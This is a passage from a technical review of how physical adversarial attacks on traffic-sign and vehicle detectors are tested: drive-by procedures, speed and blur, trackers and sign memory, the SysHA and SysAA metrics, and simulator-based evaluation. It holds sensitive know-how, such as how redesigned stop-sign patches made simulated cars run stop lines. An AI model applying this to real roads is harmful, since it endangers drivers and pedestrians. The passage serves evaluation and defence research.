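In most of the tests so far, the camera stood still for each picture. On a moving car, the distance, angle and sharpness of the picture change together, and the camera is at each position only briefly. A drive-by test films the object as the car approaches it. This covers the views a car gets in practice, but no two approaches are identical, so frames of the clean and patched object are harder to match.

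### The procedure

The tester needs a closed road, because an altered sign on a public road could mislead other drivers or their cars. The remaining steps keep the runs as similar as possible.

1. Drive towards the clean object and note the distance at which the model first finds it. Start every later run from farther away than that.
2. Fix the camera rigidly behind the windscreen. A passenger who points a phone at the sign keeps it in view for longer than a fixed camera would.
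3. Hold one speed through the whole approach, and log it.
4. Alternate runs with the clean object, the patch and the control patch.
5. Record the car's position for every frame.
6. Repeat each kind of run several times, and report each approach separately.

Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, which is too coarse for the fifth step. Marks on the road work better, and the tester can also calculate the distance from the sign's width in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a one-pixel error in a stop sign's measured width at 20 metres shifts the estimate by about half a metre. Once every frame has a distance, the tester can compare clean and patched frames from the same stretch of road.

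### The main designs

Eykholt and colleagues added a drive-by stage to their stationary test. They filmed clean and altered signs while driving along a straight track, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and stopping once they had passed it. They classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a car's computer would probably skip frames too. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference. As in the stationary test, they cropped the signs by hand, and the classifier read every clean sign correctly.

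*Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a short precursor to *DARTS*, used software to find the sign. It tested altered traffic signs, altered company logos and custom signs made from blank discs, all printed as 30-inch (76 cm) posters. In a 2020 road test, a projector shone the pattern onto a real stop sign shortly before sunset.

The first four rows of the table show how the method developed, but the models in them are too old to indicate how current systems would respond.

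| Test | Start | Speed | Camera and frames used | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 (history) | 76 m | 0–32 km/h | Phone; every 10th frame | Two recordings of the clean sign, and two with the German classifier | Poster 100%; stickers 84.8% (US classifier) and 87.5% (German) |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, *Rogue Signs*, 2018 (history) | 24 m | 16 km/h | GoPro, 30 frames per second; every 5th frame | Two signs per attack; runs not stated | Traffic signs 95.74%; logos 56.60%; custom signs 95.24% |
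| Sitawarin and colleagues, *DARTS*, 2018 (history) | 25 m | 16 km/h | Same camera and sampling | Two signs per attack; average of three runs | Traffic signs 92.82%; logos 52.50%; custom signs 96.51% |
| Projector test, 2020 (history) | 18 m | 10–15 km/h | Phone, 240 frames per second; grouped by distance | Not stated | 100% on two classifiers; over 77% on two detectors |
| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, 2025 | 30 m | 10 and 30 km/h | All frames, cropped | One video per pattern in each of five scenarios | 79.8% to 99.4% |
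| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | The car's own camera; a passenger reads the display | Ten passes per scenario | 97% of passes |

The results column mixes several measures. In both of their papers, Sitawarin and colleagues count only frames with a detected sign, while Ma and colleagues count whole passes.

Some of the percentages come from few frames. The three rates in *Rogue Signs* match 45 of 47, 30 of 53 and 20 of 21 frames, or multiples of those counts. If the smallest counts are correct, one frame changes a rate by two to five points. The *DARTS* averages differ from the earlier rates by one to four points, about what a few frames would produce.

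A run can also start too close to the sign to cover the whole approach. If a detector finds the clean sign from 60 metres, a run that starts at 25 metres misses more than half of the relevant road. The end of the approach is missing too, because the sign leaves a fixed camera's view before the car reaches it. In the projector test this happened at about 7 metres, so the result doesn't cover closer views.

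### How speed changes the average

Averaging an attack's success rate over frames gives more weight to the parts of the approach where the car moves slowly. Suppose a car approaches a sign from 100 metres away while its camera records 30 frames per second, and the attack succeeds in 90% of frames in the far third of the approach, 50% in the middle third and 10% in the near third. The car holds 30 km/h in one run, and in another it covers the far, middle and near thirds at 60, 30 and 20 km/h.

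| | Far third | Middle third | Near third | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 50% | 10% | |
| Frames at a steady 30 km/h | 120 | 120 | 120 | 180 successes in 360, or 50% |
| Frames when slowing down | 60 | 120 | 180 | 132 successes in 360, or 37% |

Both runs last 12 seconds and use the same patch, camera and road. When the car slows down, the three parts of the run contribute frames in the ratio 1:2:3, and this alone lowers the success rate by 13 points. Using only every fifth or tenth frame doesn't correct this, because it removes the same share of frames from each part.

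If an attack works better at close range, braking raises its measured success rate instead. With rates of 10%, 50% and 90% from far to near, the slowing car would record an overall rate of 63%. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tests stripes of light on signs and reports that its measures of success rose as the vehicle came closer.

The drive-by rates of Eykholt and colleagues are hard to interpret because their driving speed varied between 0 and 20 mph and they give no breakdown by distance. Readers can't tell how much the slowest part of the drive contributed. In *DARTS*, leaving out frames without a detection also changes how much each distance counts towards the rate, probably giving more weight to close range, where the sign is larger and easier to detect.

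Giving equal weight to equal stretches of road avoids the problem. The projector test used ten distance bins and reported how much the results varied within each bin.

### Reading a production car's output

Every test in the table except the last ran a research model on recorded video. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested the sign-recognition system that came with a car. They placed altered and clean speed-limit signs around a closed track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. The car's position in the lane varied, and the light changed over the several hours of testing.

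They read the system's output from the CAN bus, the network that carries messages between a car's electronic units. They had no access to the video that the system used, so they added a dashboard camera to monitor the drive. The system reacted to altered signs in four ways:

| Reaction | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Reports the original speed limit | Failure |
| Reports the attacker's speed limit | Success |
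| Reports nothing | Failure |
| Freezes for about a minute | Success |

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap. This figure is a percentage of signs, so it can't be compared with the percentages of frames in the earlier table. It also covers only signs that had already passed a test on a television screen, which started with about 1,500 candidates.

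Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the system didn't respond to the altered sign, because ignoring such a sign is a reasonable defence. This rule was strict, since an attacker who wanted to hide a speed limit would count the same result as a success. Their summary of reactions covers only the altered signs, so it doesn't show how often the system also failed to respond to clean ones.

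Running a research model on dashcam video is a different test from reading the message on the car's data bus, even if the car drives past the same sign. The dashcam has its own lens and image processing, and the researcher chooses the model, the crop and the confidence threshold. The car has its own versions of all these and may combine several frames before it reports a sign, so the message on the bus is the result of all these steps.

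The disadvantage is that the tester sees only that outcome. Morgulis and colleagues couldn't explain the freezes because they couldn't see the steps before the output. The tester also gets one result per pass, while a recorded video gives a result for every frame and can be run through other models later. Sitawarin and colleagues reused their *DARTS* videos to test a transfer attack on a second classifier. A result from a production car applies only to that car and the software it had that day.

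In their 2025 test, Ma and colleagues read the output from the car's display instead of its data bus. They drove two production cars past their posters, some directly ahead and some to the side, while a passenger in the back watched the display for the false sign. This method needs no special equipment, but the passenger may miss a symbol that appears briefly, and it doesn't give an exact time for each reading.

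Earlier tests found that some commercial systems also store the locations of signs they have detected. Ma and colleagues therefore drove away after each pass and made sure the memory was clear before the next one. Otherwise, one successful pass could have affected later ones, and ten passes would not have counted as independent trials.

### Moving a camera towards a wall

Other tests use no vehicle. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) ran what they call a "drive-through" test in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*. They pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them from far away.

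They compared three classifier designs, each trained once on US signs and once on German ones. They tested two attacks, one inconspicuous and one plainly visible. The table shows how often each attack produced the label the attacker wanted.

| Classifier design | US, inconspicuous | US, visible | German, inconspicuous | German, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, used by Eykholt and colleagues for US signs | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
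| Large network, used by Eykholt and colleagues for German signs | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Network that first straightens the image | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No classifier gave the unaltered sign the attacker's label. In digital tests on the third design trained on US signs, both attacks produced the attacker's label, with confidence of 89% and over 99%, but neither worked in any frame when printed. Pavlitska and colleagues note that these patterns were almost invisible, which may explain why the prints failed.

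Moving a camera by hand towards a printed sign is an inexpensive way to compare many models, and it tests a real print through a real lens as the sign grows in the picture. But the camera moves straight towards the sign, whereas a car passes to one side, so a roadside sign drifts towards the edge of the picture and is seen at an increasing angle. The background is also a wall instead of a changing road scene, and a hand can't reproduce a car's speed or vibration. The 100% in the table comes from an indoor approach to a flat sign, and a road test could give a different ranking.

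### What low speeds leave out

Most of the drive-by tests above took place at 30 km/h or less. Faster driving changes the blur in each frame, the number of frames and the time the car has to react.

As a car approaches a roadside sign, the sign's image moves outwards across the sensor. The distance it moves while the shutter is open is approximately

smear in pixels = f × X × v × t / d²

where f is the focal length in pixels, X is the sideways distance from the car's path to the sign, v is the speed, t is the exposure time and d is the distance ahead. The table assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 3 metres to the side and a camera that records 30 frames per second.

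| Speed | Time to cover 25 m | Frames | Every 5th frame | Smear at 10 m, 1/1,000 s exposure | Smear at 10 m, 1/30 s exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 5.6 s | 169 | 34 | 0.1 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 1.8 s | 54 | 11 | 0.4 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 0.9 s | 27 | 5 | 0.8 pixels | 28 pixels |

In bright sun, with a short exposure, the smear stays below one pixel even at 100 km/h, so testing at low speed makes little difference. In dim light the difference is large, because the smear at 100 km/h is wider than a 20 cm patch at 10 metres, which spans 20 pixels. The same smear could stop the model from recognising the clean sign, so a clean run at the same speed is needed to tell whether the attack has become weaker. Vibration adds blur that the formula leaves out.

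*TPatch* (2024) checks whether blur from ordinary driving could activate its patch, which should stay inactive until a deliberate trigger distorts the image. The researchers took pictures while driving at 40 to 60 km/h in low light and matched the blur to a simulated one. They then tested the patch in software by applying the simulated blur to 500 images, and it never activated the patch. Blur five times as strong, which they equate with 200 to 300 km/h, activated it in 5.2% of cases.

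A faster car also has less time to respond after it reads the sign correctly. If an attack fails only in the last 10 metres, a car at 10 km/h has 3.6 seconds left, while a car at 50 km/h has 0.7 seconds. A slow test can therefore make an attack look harmless even though it would leave a faster car too little time to brake.

Studies that directly compare speeds cover a narrow range. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* reports an average success rate over five scenarios of 90.8% at 10 km/h and 88.5% at 30 km/h. The rate fell by up to 12 percentage points in four scenarios and rose by 6 in the fifth. The researchers couldn't test higher speeds. The study of light stripes found no noticeable relation between speed and success at about 10, 20 and 30 km/h.

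*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which tests fluorescent markings lit by an ultraviolet lamp, suggests that attacks may succeed less often at higher speeds. Below 10 km/h, success against four classifiers stayed above 93%, but at 15 km/h the attack fooled one detector, Faster R-CNN, only 77% of the time. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) recorded success rates of 60% to 81% in tests that started 25 metres from the sign, at about 6 and 30 km/h, on a straight road and round a corner.

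These results show no consistent effect of speed below 30 km/h, and they aren't enough to tell what happens at 50 or 100 km/h. Morgulis and colleagues drove at up to 70 km/h, but their 40% figure combines all speeds. A faster run produces fewer frames, which testers can imitate with existing video. Keeping every sixth frame of a run at 16 km/h leaves about as many frames as a run at 100 km/h. To test the effects of blur and how the car responds, they still have to drive at that speed.

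## From frame counts to the response of the whole system

A tester cannot tell from a success rate over frames whether a car will stop, because the car's software combines many frames before it acts. Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a stop sign in 50 of 100 frames, a success rate of 50%. If the detector misses every second frame, a tracker will probably follow the sign throughout. If it misses the first 50, the software detects the sign late and the car may stop past the line. If it misses the last 50, the tracker may lose the sign, but perhaps only after the car has stopped.

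### Voting over frames

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine frames. For example, software might report a sign only if the model detects it in at least three of the last five frames. The table shows how often such a vote misses the sign if detection in each frame is independent of the others.

| Frames in which the model misses the sign | Votes that miss the sign |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
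| 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% |

Voting weakens a hiding attack that works in fewer than half the frames and strengthens one that works in more than half. But a car takes many votes as it approaches a sign. If the attack hides the sign in 60% of frames, 20 separate votes would all miss it in only about one approach in 2,000.

An attack that changes the label must also produce the same wrong label repeatedly. If 40% of frames give the attacker's label, 35% the correct one and 25% a mixture of others, a system that requires a majority outputs no label, while one that picks the most common label outputs the attacker's.

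### Tracking and runs of missed frames

A tracker usually starts a track after a few detections in a row and deletes it after a run of misses. In their 2023 study of stop-sign attacks, Wang, Luo and colleagues tried three published settings, which delete a track after 5, 6 or 40 missed frames. The next table gives the chance that a detector misses the sign in every frame of a given stretch, again assuming the frames are independent.

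| Frames missed on average | 6 in a row | 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

A tracker that reacts slowly to detector errors makes even a very strong attack unreliable. *SoK* cites an estimate that an attack can fool the detector in up to 98% of frames without affecting tracking.

Some papers therefore report an attack's success rate over its best run of frames. The tester slides a window of fixed length along the recording and takes the highest success rate at any position. *Seeing isn't Believing* proposed this with a window of 100 frames. *SoK* used 50 frames in simulated drives at 10 to 30 mph, with a tracker that deleted a track after 40 missed detections.

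An attack's score in its best run was a poor guide to the car's behaviour. The ShapeShifter attack scored close to 100% at every speed but made the car run the stop sign only at 10 mph. Even at that speed, it failed with one of the three versions of the driving software, probably the one that also took the sign from a stored map. Two other attacks scored 100% at 10 mph but never caused a violation.

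The score does not show where the run of misses occurred. At 20 frames per second, 40 frames last two seconds, in which a car travels 9 metres at 10 mph and 27 metres at 30 mph. With the gentle braking used in the simulation, a car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop. To delete the track before the car has to brake at that speed, an attack would have to hide the sign continuously from about 53 metres to 26 metres away. Even 50 consecutive misses would be too late if they occurred close to the sign.

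### Stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues fed the detection rates they had measured on the road into SVL, a driving simulator, to see whether a car would stop. They had measured each rate over at least 400 frames, in distance bands from 45 metres down to 4 metres. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of the real frames in a band, the simulation discarded each detection in that band with 60% probability.

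The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a controller of the kind used in the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The researchers counted a violation if the car crossed the stop line. They made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with varied starting positions.

| Attack | Detector | Average frames missed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
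| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

RP2 is the detector version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, SIB comes from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE is an attack from 2022. Tracking defeated all three because they worked best at long range and worst in the last 15 to 20 metres.

The researchers then redesigned RP2 and FTE to account for the car's motion and braking. Earlier attackers had optimised their patches over sign sizes drawn uniformly from a range, but a car approaching at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign is small. The number of frames at a pixel size s is proportional to 1/s², so the new method drew sizes in that proportion. It also used only the sizes seen between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the last point at which the car can still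 stop.

For RP2 at 25 mph, the change in size sampling alone raised the average share of missed frames from 71.2% to 74.2%, and violations rose from 0% to 90%. The average barely moved because most of the improvement fell in the critical distances, where the miss rate went from 33.1% to 54.7%. With both changes, the results were:

| Attack and detector | Average frames missed | Missed in the critical range | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
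|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10%, 80% and 100% |

The table includes only speeds at which the car never ran the clean sign. The 10% result also required an extra smoothing term in the optimisation.

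The zero violation rates for the original attacks depend partly on the simulated car's settings. At 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations with hard braking at 6 m/s². With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², violations occurred in 20% of runs when the tracker deleted a track after 6 misses, and in 50% with a tracker that deleted a track after 5 misses and started one a frame sooner. The gentler braking needs about 36 metres at that speed, and at 35 to 40 metres YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. Without clean-sign runs at the same settings, it is unclear how many of those violations the attack caused.

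Discarding each detection independently may also have helped the car. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle can spoil many frames in a row, and consecutive misses are more likely than the same number of scattered ones to make the tracker delete a track. Replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses would preserve these runs of misses.

The result for stop signs does not extend to every object. When the same researchers digitally added a published adversarial T-shirt to videos of a pedestrian, the unmodified attack caused collisions in 60% to 100% of simulated runs at 35 mph, depending on the detector, and in 0% to 20% at 25 mph. They also did not report a collision rate for an ordinary shirt in these tests.

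### Cars that remember a sign

A tracker drops a sign after failing to detect it for a few frames or seconds, but some production cars keep the sign in memory much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this in four recent car models. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had stood.

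Three of the cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. A remembered stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the sign's location, and a remembered speed limit appeared as the car passed that location. The fourth car, which reads only stop signs, did not remember the sign in any trial. The researchers call the effect spatial memorization because the car clears the sign based on position, not elapsed time.

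This memory hinders hiding attacks and helps appearing attacks. Suppose an attack fails in every frame of the far half of an approach and succeeds in every frame of the near half, for an average success rate of 50%. A hiding attack with these results fails overall, because the car detects the real sign in the far half and stores it. An appearing attack succeeds, because the car detects the false sign in the near half and stores that.

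When an attack makes a system read one sign as another, the result depends on whether later readings replace earlier ones. If they do, the speed limit a car displays comes from the readings taken closest to the sign; otherwise, it comes from those taken farthest away.

### Deriving SysHA and SysAA

Few researchers can borrow several cars for testing, so Wang, Xie and colleagues devised two measures that estimate the effect of sign memory from ordinary frame-level results. SysHA covers hiding attacks and SysAA covers appearing attacks.

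Let d be the distance from which the model detects the clean sign. The tester divides d into n equal bands and measures the attack's frame-level success rate in each, f₁ to fₙ. Let t be the shortest time the car needs to memorise a sign, and let v be the car's speed. The car travels vt in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) memory segments, each of which gives the car one chance to memorise the sign.

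A hiding attack must succeed in all m segments. If the segments are independent, the chance of this is the product of their success rates. Each band contains m/n segments, so its rate enters the product m/n times:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

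If all m segments have the same success rate x, these reduce to x^m for a hiding attack and 1 − (1 − x)^m for an appearing attack. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%.

| Success in each segment (x) | Segments (m) | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
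| 20% | 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 90% | 5 | 59.0% | over 99.9% |

At equal segment rates, SysAA is never lower than SysHA, because an attack that succeeds in every segment also succeeds in at least one. The researchers consider two to five segments realistic, because a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars needed no more than one second to memorise it.

### Re-scoring published attacks

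Wang, Xie and colleagues printed their own versions of the three hiding attacks, tested them outdoors on the detectors they were made for, and calculated SysHA from the results. Each SysHA value is an average over three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph, and 20 memory times, from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Measure | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames missed, 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
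| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Frame average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

One weak band is enough to make a hiding attack fail. SysHA also avoids a fault of the frame average, which rises when bands at 100% are added. The RP2 rates match those in the 2023 study, where three more such bands, all beyond 30 metres, raised the average to 71.2%. Those bands would leave SysHA unchanged, because each multiplies it by 1.

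The new measures can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model it was made for, the SIB hiding attack had about three times the frame-level success of the appearing attack from the same paper. Under the new measures, the hiding attack scored 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%. Adding a design feature to another appearing attack raised its frame average from below 70% to above 80%, but raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

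But the scores can be no more reliable than the per-frame success rates behind them. In the 2023 study, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 9.6% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, compared with 99.2% here. The difference may arise because the earlier study printed images supplied by the attack's inventors, while the later one reproduced the attack.

### What the measures assume

The most doubtful assumption is that segments are independent. All the segments of one approach share the same print, weather and camera, so an attack that works in one is probably more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, the conditions on the day make the attack work in every segment or in none. With x = 0.5 and five segments, both kinds of attack would then succeed in 50% of approaches, instead of 3.1% (SysHA) and 96.9% (SysAA). If segments tend to succeed and fail together, SysHA is too low and SysAA is too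 high.

The same researchers' tests on real cars are weak evidence of this, since each attack succeeded in all three passes or failed in all three. A direct check would need perhaps 20 or more recorded approaches. The tester would compare the share of approaches in which the attack succeeded in every segment with the product of the success rates for each segment.

The memory time is also largely a guess. The shortest display the researchers tried was one second, which was always long enough for the cars that remember signs, so the true time could be much shorter. The table below applies the SysHA formula directly to the measured band rates at 30 mph.

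| Assumed memory time | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15% | 70% | 7% |
| 0.5 seconds | 2% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 seconds | under 0.1% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 seconds | under 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

SIB's reported 45.1% is therefore an average over values from almost zero to more than 70%. The three attacks rank in the same order at every memory time, so SysHA is more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how often one would succeed.

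The formulas also treat the share of frames in which the attack works as its chance of succeeding in the whole segment. Suppose a segment has 20 frames and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each one, independently of the others. The formulas would put the attack's chance of success in that segment at 90%. But if the car memorises a sign after detecting it in a single frame, the attack succeeds only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the car must detect the sign in at least half the frames, the attack almost always succeeds.

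### Counting stops for a false sign

SysAA counts an appearing attack as successful even if the car memorises the false sign in the last few metres. Memorising it that late may be enough to put a symbol on the display but too late to make the car brake.

Ma and colleagues tested whether fake-sign posters made with their method, DiffSign, would cause a car to brake. They ran the driving software from *SoK* in the simulator CARLA and counted the trials in which the car stopped for a false stop sign. Each poster had ten trials from random starting positions. The car stopped in all ten trials with the DiffSign poster and in none with three posters made with earlier methods, including SIB.

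The three other posters serve as controls, showing that the car did not stop for just any poster. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range. In physical tests, YOLOv3 classified their poster as a stop sign from up to 30 metres away, but SIB's only from about 15 metres. SIB's failure in the simulator shows that success in one segment does not guarantee that a car will stop.

Ma and colleagues also argue that sign memory could turn their stop sign's 47.8% frame-level success at night into 100% at the system level. They infer this from the frame rates. Their drive-by tests in production cars used other signs on a sunny afternoon, and the observer recorded only what the display showed.

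Ten trials is also a small sample. An attack that makes a car stop in 20% of trials would have about an 11% chance of producing no stops in ten. The difference between 100% and 0% is large enough to rank the posters, but the sample is too small to estimate either rate precisely.

### When frame-level rates are useful

Wang, Xie and colleagues use frame-level measures in their own formulas and do not dispute the value of these measures. If a car stops correctly in front of an altered sign, only the frame results can show whether the model recognised the sign despite the patch or the tracker compensated for the model's errors. Frame results also show developers the distances and angles at which a model fails and whether retraining has helped. The frame is the right unit of measurement for a system that acts on one photograph, such as a barrier camera that reads number plates.

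Frame results are most useful when researchers publish them in order, with the time, distance and confidence score of every frame, for both clean and attacked runs. Others can then apply a different voting rule, tracker or memory rule to the same data. They can also see whether the misses came in one long gap, which an average over distance bands hides.

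## Simulators and reconstructed scenes as substitutes for physical tests

Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated the car's tracking and braking but took their detection rates from printed signs on a real road. Other researchers also use software to render the model's input images. This saves money, since *SoK* estimates that one self-driving test vehicle costs about $250,000. Testers can also render the same frame with and without a patch, which is never quite possible outdoors. But a success rate on rendered images is only a prediction of the rate on photographs.

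### Game engines

CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, runs on Unreal Engine, software made for video games. Its streets consist of 3D models, each a mesh of small flat shapes with an image, called a texture, wrapped around it. To test a patch, the tester changes part of the texture of a sign or car, then sets the weather, the sun and the position of a virtual camera. For each pixel, the engine calculates which surface the camera would see and how bright it would look. The detector then processes the finished image as it would a photograph.

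The tester can therefore repeat one drive in many conditions. *SoK* used the simulator SVL to test a car at 25 mph in sunny, cloudy and rainy weather at noon, and in sun at sunrise and sunset. The conditions hardly affected the ShapeShifter attack, which hid the stop sign in 66.0% to 69.8% of frames within 30 metres. RP2's rate varied more, from 36.8% under cloud to 54.6% at sunset, and at noon it was higher in rain than in sun. The researchers did not compare the simulated weather with real weather, so it is unknown whether real rain would help RP2.

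Everything in a simulated picture is artificial, including the shapes of the buildings and the way the patch reflects light. The pictures also tend to be too clean. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which tests patches on models that control robots, found more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion in real videos than in simulated ones.

### Renderers that pass gradients back

To improve a texture, an attacker needs the gradient, which is how much the detector's score would change if each point of the texture became slightly lighter or darker. CARLA produces detailed pictures but no gradients for the texture, as *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) points out.

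A differentiable renderer draws an object in a way that lets a computer calculate how each pixel depends on the texture. Sharp edges make this difficult because a pixel at the edge of a car switches abruptly from car to background. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a renderer that makes these transitions gradual and blends neighbouring points of the texture.

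Many attacks on car detectors combine such a renderer with CARLA. *FCA* (2021), which covers a whole car in an adversarial pattern, works as follows:

1. CARLA produces a picture of an ordinary car on a street.
2. A separate model marks the pixels that belong to the car.
3. The differentiable renderer draws the same car from the same position, with the current pattern on it.
4. Software pastes the drawn car over the original one.
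5. The detector processes the picture, and the gradient shows how to change the pattern.

The tester controls the pattern and the viewpoint, but the car and the street come from different programs and may not match. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) found a significant discrepancy when earlier methods passed only position coordinates from one program to the other, so its own method also passes the environment settings. *CNCA* (2024) trains a network on CARLA pictures of plain-coloured cars to add the effects of the surroundings to the drawn car. According to *RAUCA* (2024), some earlier renderers also could not wrap the pattern accurately around the car, which may have made attacks built with them weaker in the real world.

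### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

3D Gaussian splatting starts from photographs of a real place taken from several positions. Software estimates the camera's position for each photograph and finds a rough cloud of points in the scene. It turns the points into soft-edged ellipsoids, called Gaussians, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. It then adjusts them until pictures rendered from the original camera positions closely match the photographs. To draw a new view, it projects each Gaussian onto the picture as a soft blot and blends the blots.

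In a scene reconstructed from photographs, the tester can move the camera freely, but views far from any of the original photographs are partly guesswork. The lighting is also fixed. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-PGA* that the standard method stores light and surface colour together, as a colour that varies with the viewing direction. An attacker who optimises a pattern in such a scene may get a different pattern for each direction, which nobody can print.

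Lou and colleagues store the colour, roughness and metallic shine of the car's surface separately from the light, so that they can relight the car. A generative model then redraws the background to match. The tester can control the light, but the background is no longer a record of the real place.

| Substitute | What the tester controls | What is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Camera, weather, light, traffic and the car's movement | The whole scene, including how surfaces reflect light |
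| Differentiable renderer | Pattern and viewpoint, with gradients; light in some versions | The object and its lighting, and the join with the background |
| Reconstructed scene | Camera position and lens settings | The inserted patch, views far from the photographs, and any new lighting |

### Optimising and scoring in the same renderer

An optimiser uses anything that lowers the detector's score, including features that exist only in the renderer. For example, it may rely on a faint contrast that real camera noise would hide. If researchers then score the attack in the same renderer, the contrast is still there and the attack looks stronger than it is.

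Testing at new locations in the same simulator does not remove this bias. Liu and colleagues optimised their camouflage on pictures from 60 locations in CARLA and tested it at 20 others. This checks whether the camouflage depends on particular streets, but CARLA renders cars and light the same way at all 80 locations.

One of their experiments shows how much the renderer can matter. They re-optimised several older attacks through their own renderer, which takes the car's position and the lighting from CARLA, and the attacks' success rates in CARLA rose. The new renderer may be closer to reality or only closer to CARLA, and scores from CARLA can't show which.

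Agreement between papers is weak evidence too if they share a simulator. *ALLUDE* (2026) lists five earlier camouflage attacks on vehicles, and four of them combine CARLA with a neural renderer. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) has a similar problem. It compares patches optimised on flat images with patches optimised in 3D scenes, using 5,910 fully rendered scenes. These seem to come from the same renderer used to optimise the 3D patches, which would favour those patches.

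A second renderer that was not used in the optimisation gives a fairer score, although it may share some of the first one's simplifications. A physical test is better still. Lou and colleagues report that their attack reduced average precision by 6.56% more than the best competing method in digital tests and by 6.12% more in physical ones. The attack's advantage was therefore about the same in both settings, although each method's own results may have differed between them.

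### AdvScene and the operational envelope

AdvScene, the system built by Yuan and Zhang, measures existing patches instead of making stronger ones. It has four stages:

1. Reconstruct a real scene from photographs, without a patch, by Gaussian splatting.
2. Choose one view, called the anchor view, and use an existing attack method to optimise a flat patch for it.
3. Insert the patch into the reconstructed scene.
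4. Render the scene from many camera positions and run the victim model on each picture.

The third stage is the hardest, because a single view does not show how far away the patch is. A patch floating in front of a sign can look the same from the anchor view as one stuck to it. AdvScene fits a plane to the front of the object, adds new Gaussians there for the patch's fine detail, and limits how far they can move. It also recolours the object's existing Gaussians without moving them. From other viewpoints, it penalises changes outside the area the patch should cover.

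The result is an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which a fixed patch succeeds. Yuan and Zhang write it as

E = {θ ∈ Θ | S(θ) = 1}

where Θ is the set of conditions considered and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under condition θ and 0 if it fails. Each θ specifies the direction in which the camera points, its position relative to the object, and lens settings such as zoom. If a patch works only between 1 and 3 metres away and within 30 degrees of head-on, those positions form its envelope.

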